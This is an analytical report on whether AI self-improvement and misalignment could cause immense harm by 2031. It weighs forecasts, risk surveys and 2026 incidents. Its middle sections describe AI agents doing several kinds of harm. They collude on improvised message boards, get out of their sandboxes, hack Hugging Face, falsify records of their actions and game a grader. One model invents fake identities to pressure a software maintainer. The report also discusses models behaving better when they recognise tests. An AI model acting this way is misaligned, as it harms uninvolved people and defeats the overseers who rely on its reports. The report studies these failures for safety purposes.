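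Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. That is worrying, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, and a limit that hasn't appeared at twice the old pace might still appear at four times the old pace. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says chips may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

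The made-up example's 50% by September 2031 is reasonable for a loop in which AI does most of the research and people still supply chips and some direction. Anyone who prefers 10% has to explain why time horizons will soon grow less than half as fast, or why success on checkable tasks will carry over so poorly to the rest of research. The evidence for a loop that runs on software improvements alone is much weaker, because nobody has published a good measurement of how quickly ideas get harder to find once AI does the research.

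### What each side should expect by 2028

The table compares the two views at March 2028, OpenAI's target date. It projects task lengths in hours, using METR's current pace for those who share Engels's sense of urgency and the older pace of doubling every seven months for the sceptics. The OpenAI projections start from three hours, roughly the task length at which OpenAI's agents now succeed almost half the time.

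| What to look at in March 2028 | If a loop is close | If the sceptics are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | About 590 hours | About 130 hours or less |
| Length of OpenAI's own tasks that agents finish about half the time | About 80 hours, or two working weeks | About 16 hours, or two working days |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | Many | Few |
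| Pace of progress at Anthropic, compared with before October 2025 | Well above twice, and rising | Around twice or falling |
| Choice of research directions | AI makes many of the decisions | People make nearly all of them |

The last three rows are better tests than the first. METR's time horizon could reach 590 hours while people still made every important decision. AI would then be an extraordinarily fast programmer, but improving AI would still require human researchers. If AI began to choose good research directions, a time horizon of only 130 hours would not be very reassuring.

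Mowshowitz cites a forecast that can be tested sooner, an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If people are still clearly in charge of that research in 2028, Todd's forecast will have failed, but Engels's will not have, because his window will still have more than three years left.

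METR will find its measure increasingly hard to use. To time one skilled person on a 590-hour task, it would have to pay for almost 15 weeks of full-time work, and that person might fail. By 2028, AI companies will probably hold the best evidence, and Anthropic has already shown that a company may want to keep much of it private.

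## Whether recent misbehaviour shows that alignment is falling behind

The incidents Engels cites show that current AI models sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, and that their developers can fail to notice for weeks. These incidents don't show that models are becoming less aligned over time, and other evidence is mixed. OpenAI found that several kinds of misbehaviour became more common as it trained the model behind the largest incident. But when the UK's AI Security Institute replayed the other main incident, newer Claude models behaved better than the one that caused it.

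Alignment could be falling behind even if models are behaving better. A model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor can still do more damage if it is a much better hacker and companies give it more to do.

Press accounts of Engels's post, such as IT之家's, don't name the cases he meant, but each kind of misbehaviour he listed fits a case that was already public when he posted on 12 September.

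| Item on Engels's list | Closest public case, all from July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Colluding | About 1,200 OpenAI agents share information on an unauthorised message board |
| Breaking into companies | About 700 of them take part in an attack on Hugging Face |
| Hiding what they did | Some of them falsify parts of the records of their own actions |
| Manipulating people | Claude Mythos 5 invents people to press a software developer into accepting malicious code |

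Three of the four examples come from one episode at OpenAI, so the list is less varied than it sounds. In a separate case of collusion, agents used a German-language wiki as a message board, but they were also OpenAI's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Each worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had turned off its safeguards against hacking to find out the most the models could do.

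According to OpenAI, the problem had begun two months earlier, on 8 May, when the company accidentally gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software, and left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a data file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

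OpenAI had several chances to stop this. By 26 May agents had got online through the server, and an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company fixed the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board, built in a different way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

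Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, using flaws in its systems and login details that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that intrusion a week after OpenAI first admitted its role.

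The known damage was modest. Hugging Face had to replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and strengthen its defences, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also reported the attack to law enforcement. An attacker who wanted to cause harm could have done much more with the same access.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, after an alarm about its internal systems. Fortune (2026) treats that delay as one of the main lessons, since a company can't interrupt an attack it doesn't know about. OpenAI went public on 21 July, and Hugging Face's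 chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked.

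They found that most of the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that served as proof of a successful break-in. But they expected the grader to read their records and fail any agent that had got the code by cheating. They looked for ways to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked.

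OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have submitted the code and passed without attacking anyone.

It is alarming how readily the agents joined the attack, though nothing in this suggests a plan to take power. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that alerted a person, and only three to six that considered it.

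Some agents did observe limits. One recognised the attack as malicious and didn't take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and a third vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). This third agent seems to have been the one that first got Hugging Face's servers to reveal data they shouldn't have. Its training had apparently taught it not to manipulate people by email, but hadn't stopped it from breaking into Hugging Face.

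The evidence that agents hid their behaviour is also narrower than Engels's list might suggest. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded, in small and obvious tests. Their written reasoning about tampering concerned the automated grader, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid human attention. In the clearest examples, agents put bland, false descriptions on malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

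The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and that they can't rule out that it deliberately deceived them. They had also agreed with OpenAI to leave some questions out, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. Their work is the best account of what happened that week, but it can't show whether alignment is falling behind.

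### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests frontier models. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran two hacking challenges a total of 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains.

In ten of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, and Cyber Daily reports that 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited users. The other two came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

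In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI knows of no resulting harm, and its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the agents' attempts as unsuccessful.

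AISI's staff spotted the activity themselves on 28 July. They opened an investigation within an hour, stopped the tests and published an account a week later. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that they also searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, although the agents had been active for up to three days.

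AISI concluded that the agents had shown "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" of a severity it hadn't expected, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. It listed five possible contributing factors, including the missing safeguards and the lack of instructions about what the agents must not do online, as Out-Law notes. The missing instructions excuse the agents only a little, because people who set a hacking puzzle don't normally need to tell the solver not to invent people to bully a volunteer. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

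Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents that are easier to excuse, because Claude attacked real computers while acting mostly on bad information. All four took place in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched a large collection of transcripts for similar cases, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as severe.

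### From incidents to a trend

These cases are harder to dismiss than misbehaviour towards a fictional company in a laboratory, because Hugging Face, the Modal customer and the maintainer were real and none of them had agreed to take part in a test.

The public also learned of several cases late. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before it became public in September. Fortune reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anyone who judged OpenAI's models in June by what was public would have thought them much better behaved than they were. Outsiders can't easily know how much the public record leaves out today.

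But a growing list of incidents doesn't show that agents misbehave more often. If a company runs four times as many agents as it did a year ago and has twice as many incidents, the rate of incidents per agent has halved. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases had also already happened by the end of June, so the later announcements reflect when the company looked and what it chose to disclose.

Candid companies also look worse than secretive ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, found some of the revelations in Anthropic's August risk report alarming. But in *Anthropic Risk Report* he called the company's report a moderately positive update overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to admit to all of them.

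OpenAI's review of its own training is better evidence of a trend. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded it for a perfect match.

When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that cheating had risen over the runs that led to the research model. In one run, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to probe. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that weren't supposed to have it, rose sharply.

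OpenAI's findings are evidence for the mechanism in the earlier reconstruction, where a flawed grader teaches a model to cheat. They suggest that e, the formula's term for new misbehaviour from training, can be large when nobody is watching. They provide little evidence about r, the share of old flaws that survives, because OpenAI measured the rise in misbehaviour before trying to correct it.

OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That exact combination may have been rare, but the conditions behind it are not unusual. The message board grew out of an unfinished spreadsheet and a missing data file, and people give AI agents tasks with missing files every day. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work. Companies are giving agents longer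 and longer tasks, so if nothing else changes, this kind of misbehaviour should become more common.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI's experiments after the breach. In preliminary results, running OpenAI's models with the standard instructions and software that customers use could cut the rate at which they attacked systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. The company also found that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested.

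These results are good news for ordinary users, but less reassuring about AI self-improvement. A hundredfold cut would reduce 700 attackers to seven, but a single agent found a way into Hugging Face and shared it. And AI systems that help build their successors would work in training runs and internal experiments, where OpenAI had left out these protections. The company has since begun extending its monitoring to such work. It estimates that its current system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

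That estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues noticed that even agents that readily falsified their actions seemed to make no effort to disguise their reasoning. A monitor of this kind would be much less useful if later models learned to disguise theirs.

The missing safeguards in the AISI test are a weak argument against Engels for a similar reason. These filters block dangerous hacking regardless of what the model tries to do. Mythos 5 might well not have got as far with them on, so the test probably overstates the danger to the public. But alignment is about what the model itself tries to do, and the missing filters don't explain why Mythos 5 invented people.

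### Why improvement in newer models is hard to read

AISI later replayed the scenario with several Claude models and published the results in October 2026 as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and said more often that they were being tested.

That second result makes the first hard to interpret. A model might attack less because its training has improved, or because it has become better at recognising tests and behaves well in them. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model attacks at rate a when it takes a situation to be real and at rate b when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, the rate that researchers observe is

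observed rate = (1 − q) × a + q × b

Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the situations it believes are real and 2% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises one test in ten, researchers would see it attack in 9.2% of tests. If its successor recognises six in ten but is otherwise identical, they would see it attack in 5.2%. The attack rate would seem to have fallen by almost half, but the newer model would be just as dangerous outside the laboratory.

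The bias could also run the other way. A model that thinks a hacking exercise is simulated may attack more freely because nobody would get hurt. In that case b is higher than a, and the newer models have improved more than the replays suggest.

Another AISI result helps a little. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. If the model believed this, then a and b were close together, so recognising a test would make little difference to how often it attacked, and the improvement in newer models would be mostly genuine. But the model may not have believed it, and newer models may react differently. The result is also disturbing, because when AISI asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

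A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers can't solve the problem just by discarding the runs in which it mentions one. They could suppress the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, as Anthropic has done with an earlier Claude model, and see whether the attacks return. They could also study how models behave in real use, though serious misbehaviour there should be rare and someone has to notice it.

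On balance, the replays are modest evidence that Anthropic's newer models are better aligned, at least in situations like this one. They are also some of the best evidence against the claim, attributed to Engels, that models seem to be getting less aligned. But they cover one scenario and one company's models, and Anthropic knew about the incident before it released its later models.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

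Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to generalise to situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of how to achieve this.

The researchers trained older Claude models in different ways, then measured how often the models misbehaved in a set of fictional dilemmas. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. It had learned to handle one kind of problem without learning to behave better in general.

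Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked much better. Its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the training examples were quite different from the test, in which the AI itself had the chance to misbehave. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The title reflects the apparent lesson that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from a list of correct responses.

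This is encouraging, because it shows that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. If such methods keep working on stronger models, alignment could improve quickly and fairly cheaply. But the results are still far from the reliability Engels wants. If a model passes all 1,000 independent test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. That is far too high for agents that do millions of tasks a day, and the real tasks would be more varied than the tests.

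Mythos 5's behaviour in July, two months after the study came out, also shows that whatever alignment training Anthropic had given it didn't carry over to AISI's hacking challenge. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

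Lindsey's view is compatible with the May results, since most of the methods a company tries can generalise poorly even if a few do well. The view deserves more weight as a description of the current state of alignment, because it reflects broader experience and comes from people with little reason to disparage their employer's work. The May results are better evidence of what might be possible.

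Habits learned in training can carry over very well to situations where nobody wants them. OpenAI rewards its models in training for working together through an official tool, and believes this is why its agents improvised message boards when they had no such tool. The rule about staying within the task carried over much less well. If useful skills generally carry over better than the limits on them, alignment will tend to fall behind as developers train models on more skills. One episode can't establish that, but it is a better reason to worry than the number of incidents.

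### How risk can be low now and high over five years

Anthropic regularly rates the risk of catastrophe from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that month. The commentary also notes that Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons. A risk rating that relies on safeguards is less reliable if the company doesn't know whether they work.

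METR has examined some of the reasoning behind such ratings. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR was criticising the argument for Anthropic's conclusion, which could still be true. But if a company can't yet make a convincing case that today's models are safe in this respect, it will find it harder to make one for models that can do far more of the research.

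Even a sound rating of "low" would not contradict Engels, because Anthropic's August report covers the six months from February to July and his warning covers five years, or ten such periods. Suppose the chance of immense harm is 0.1% in the first six months. If it stays at 0.1% in each period, the chance over five years is about 1%. If it grows by half each period, the five-year chance is about 11%, and if it doubles each period, about 72%. Someone who looked only at the first six months couldn't tell these cases apart.

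The risk could grow even if models' behaviour doesn't get worse. In July the agents were disorganised, got some facts wrong and lost their access once Hugging Face noticed them. A maintainer stopped the worst of the AISI attempts by saying no. Much more capable agents with the same tendencies would be harder to notice and stop, and they might be working on their own successors by then.

The problem won't necessarily grow, because companies can repair their models and defences, as OpenAI started to do after July. Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose one step between its first two risk reports, but that could reflect more capable models, worse behaviour or a more careful assessment. Two reports are also too few to support a five-year forecast.

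## How the published estimates of harm compare

Engels warned of immense harm within five years but gave no firm probability, and one can't be taken from the estimates published outside Google DeepMind because most of them are for different outcomes or periods. The closest match is a 2026 survey in which AI experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at about one in five for each of two risks, though a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, which is about 5% within five years if the risk is the same every year. Several other well-known warnings include no probability.

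### Warnings from Anthropic and METR

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied on X to Jacob Coxon's resignation with his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to Axios. He gave no calculation, and GDN Online notes that he didn't explain how it would happen. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the figure as a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement, and adds that many serious researchers put the chance far lower.

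Coxon gave a deadline but no probability. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and "could" is compatible with a chance of 1% or 50%. He was reporting other people's views, and Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, narrows the group to some of the people working on AI. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, but that is his impression rather than a count.

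In a statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes that we are "likely on track" to develop systems capable of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, "quite possibly within the next few years". A system could have that ability and never use it. As with the AGI dates from Google DeepMind's co-founders, a forecast of harm would also need an estimate of how likely such a system is to do the damage, and Barnes doesn't give one.

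### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of experts on 24 risks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the survey from September to November 2025, before the incidents that alarmed Engels. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own.

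MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the work, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from each risk "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". The experts were to assume "Business as Usual", meaning that organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 20 points for "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance.

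The researchers told experts to rate an outcome by its most severe type of harm, so it counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any one of ten types. For example, it could kill more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, leave several countries without power, or bring about a total surveillance state. A software failure that cost banks $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic, but an attack that killed 900,000 people and did little other damage would only be "severe".

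These are the results for the five risks that experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts in that area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
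| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the sample for each risk ranged from 34 to 163 rather than the full 272.

The intervals show how uncertain the average is, not the spread among the experts, who disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The experts had seen each other's answers, so their final-round estimates weren't independent, and the intervals may be too narrow.

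Engels's argument is mostly about misalignment, which the survey treated as a separate risk. Saeri and colleagues report that "pragmatic", cost-effective safety measures would lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual. With the same measures, the chance of catastrophe from AI's environmental harm was higher, at 12%. This ranking is probably due partly to the survey's wide definition of "catastrophe", which covered more than AI killing a million people, and partly to different experts rating the two risks.

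Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gives the full definition, but opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The chance of more than a million deaths can't be higher than the chance of a catastrophe of any kind, and could be far lower. The published averages don't give the two chances separately.

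It is also hard to combine the risks. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the top two is 21.5% if they always occur together and 42.5% if they never do. Anyone who treated 18 risks of 10% each as independent would get

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

but the experts never estimated a joint probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. One pandemic engineered with AI's help could count under several of the 24 headings.

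### What forecasters expect

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of a 0.01–0.35% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, a threshold 800 times theirs. Even the top of that range is about one-sixtieth of the survey's figure for dangerous capabilities. Some of the gap comes from the higher threshold and some from the difference in respondents, but nobody can tell how much each contributes without asking both groups the same question.

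The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Most of the superforecasters earned that status in geopolitical tournaments, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when AGI would arrive. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

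Both dates are forecasts of the year in which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, and not forecasts of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system that took over AI research but was mediocre at legal work would not meet this definition, though it could start the loop that worries Engels.

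The experts' dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, so the overall chance by then is roughly 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance on that assumption reaches 62.5%. This happens around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

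If the panel is right, Engels's timeline is much too short. But the panel may have underestimated a related trend. Its members expected that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of about three and a half hours. On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached three hours and six minutes.

The table sets the main estimates beside Engels's warning.

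| Source | Event | Horizon | Probability | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engels | Immense harm from AI | September 2031 | "Frighteningly high" | Personal judgment |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Over 10% | Personal judgment |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | It "could" | Report of colleagues' beliefs |
| Barnes | AI becomes capable of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment | Next few years | "Quite possibly" | Personal judgment |
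| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, including financial loss alone | 2030 | 21.5% | Average of a three-round survey |
| Tournaments cited by Saeri and colleagues | AI kills 800 million people | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% | Forecasting tournaments |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | 50%, if it happens before 2100 | Panel medians |

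### Converting ten years into five

To compare Hubinger's estimate with Engels's window, you have to decide how the risk is spread over the decade. The simplest assumption is that it is the same every year. If P is the chance of the event over ten years, the chance over five is

1 − (1 − P)^(5/10)

For P = 10%, that is about 5.1%, or a little over 1% a year. Hubinger said "over" 10%, so on this assumption his five-year figure is at least 5.1%. By the same method, 20% over five years is equivalent to about 4.4% a year, or 36% over ten years.

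Extinction would be immense harm, so anyone who gives extinction a 5% chance by 2031 has to give immense harm at least a 5% chance. But a person could accept the survey's 21.5% and still think extinction by 2030 is almost impossible.

The assumption of constant risk doesn't fit Hubinger's own view well, though. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models "low" and worries about future systems that can improve themselves. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. If the danger rises as models become more capable, most of the decade's risk falls in its second half, and the constant-risk method overstates the risk for the first five years. In each row below,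 the total risk over ten years is 10%.

| Growth in yearly risk | Chance in the first five years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.1% |
| 20% a year | 3.0% |
| 50% a year | 1.2% |
| Doubles every year | 0.3% |

Extending a five-year estimate to ten years by assuming a constant yearly risk gives too low a figure if the risk is rising. If someone gives 20% for the next five years and the yearly risk grows by 20% a year, the ten-year chance is about 54%, not 36%.

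The risk could also come early, if most of the danger arises when companies first build superintelligence and passes once they get through that period safely. If 80% of Hubinger's 10% falls before September 2031, his five-year figure is 8%. His post is therefore compatible with a five-year figure anywhere from well under 1% to most of the 10%, depending on when he expects superintelligence.

The survey's five-year window also ends a year before Engels's. This makes no difference if the yearly risk is constant, but if the risk grows by half each year, moving the window a year later raises the figure from 21.5% to about 30%.

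### What the numbers are worth

No AI system has killed a million people, so nobody can estimate the chance by counting past cases. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about a fifth of them, but Hubinger can't check this estimate in a similar way. The lack of catastrophes so far is also only weak evidence that the risk is low, because even a 4.4% annual risk would leave an 84% chance of four years without one.

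The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of doom at 10–20%, but says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists his estimate with several others, the highest of which is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People in the field call this number p(doom), but some of them mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people could expect exactly the same future and still give different numbers.

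Most of the people giving high estimates chose to work on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for their survey may be unusually worried, and that experts may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in. Of the 826 experts invited through the two trackable channels, 163 completed the survey. If the other 80% would have given estimates half as high, the average for everyone invited would have been about 13% instead of 21.5%. The researchers also cite evidence that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

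The superforecasters could still be wrong. They earned their reputation on questions, mostly about geopolitics, that resolved soon enough to be scored, and it's unclear how much of that skill carries over to an unprecedented technology. People who work on AI safety also know more about how models fail.

Financial motives probably explain less. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, as a communications gaffe or fear marketing. But Hubinger wrote in it that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which would be an odd thing to say if he wanted to attract investors. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*, though he still has shares in OpenAI.

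These problems make the estimates too imprecise to distinguish a 2% chance of immense harm by 2031 from a 20% chance. They do show that others besides Engels take the risk seriously, and that confident claims of a near-zero risk have no better data behind them. A government can still use this when deciding how much to spend on prevention, since even a 2% chance would justify a large budget.

### How to score the warning in 2031

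Nobody will be able to score Engels's warning when the five years end on 12 September 2031 unless he first gives a probability for immense harm. The figure of more than 20% attributed to him is for loss of control and has no deadline.

Engels would also need to say how much harm counts and by what date it must happen. Otherwise, if an engineered virus escaped in August 2031 and killed most of its victims that winter, it would be unclear whether he had been right. Extinction would be a useless threshold because nobody would be left to judge the warning.

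Engels would also need a rule for deciding which harms to attribute to AI. In a comment on Slattery's (2026) announcement of the survey, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might have become associated with every risk because people are starting to use it for everything. By 2031 almost every hacker and bank will probably be using AI, so under a loose rule, nearly any cyberattack or financial crisis would count as harm from AI. A stricter rule would count only harm that, in the judgment of a panel chosen in advance, probably wouldn't have happened without AI.

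Engels would have to say whether his forecast assumes that companies carry on as they are. In the survey, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to about 12% with pragmatic safety measures. Engels wants the industry to slow down. If it does and nothing terrible happens, he could reasonably say that the slowdown worked, but this would be convincing in 2031 only if he had stated the condition now.

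The thresholds below are illustrations, and none comes from Engels. The first uses numbers from a question that Saeri and colleagues cite from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the second uses the survey's figure for deaths.

| Illustrative threshold, by 12 September 2031 | Would count | Would not count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses | An AI-run cyberattack that stops card payments for weeks and costs $300 billion | The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face |
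| AI causes more than 1 million deaths | A pandemic that criminals could not have engineered without AI | An attack on a power grid that kills 50,000 people |
| An AI system acting against its developer's instructions causes at least 10,000 deaths | Agents that shut down hospital systems to stop engineers from switching them off | A terrorist attack planned with an obedient model |

The third is closest to Engels's argument about misalignment. The first is the easiest to reach and could happen for reasons unrelated to self-improving AI. Engels could easily give the first a 20% chance and the second a 3% chance.

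Even a precise forecast could be tested only once. Suppose Engels had said 20% and a sceptic 2%, and you thought each equally likely to be right. If five years passed without immense harm, the odds would favour the sceptic by only about 55 to 45, because both had thought that outcome likely. They would favour Engels by about 91 to 9 if the harm did occur. Several forecasts at different thresholds, with earlier deadlines for the smaller ones, would give more evidence of his judgment, and some could be checked before 2031.

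## What more time and outside evaluation could achieve

Engels wants AI companies to slow down enough for alignment research to keep up with models' capabilities. According to 刘, he also wants people to find out how aligned today's models really are. More time would help only if researchers used it well and someone other than the developer could check their findings. Nearly all the pacing proposals of recent months would provide some time, but fewer would make the next step depend on evidence that it is safe, as Engels's argument requires.

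### What Engels plans to study

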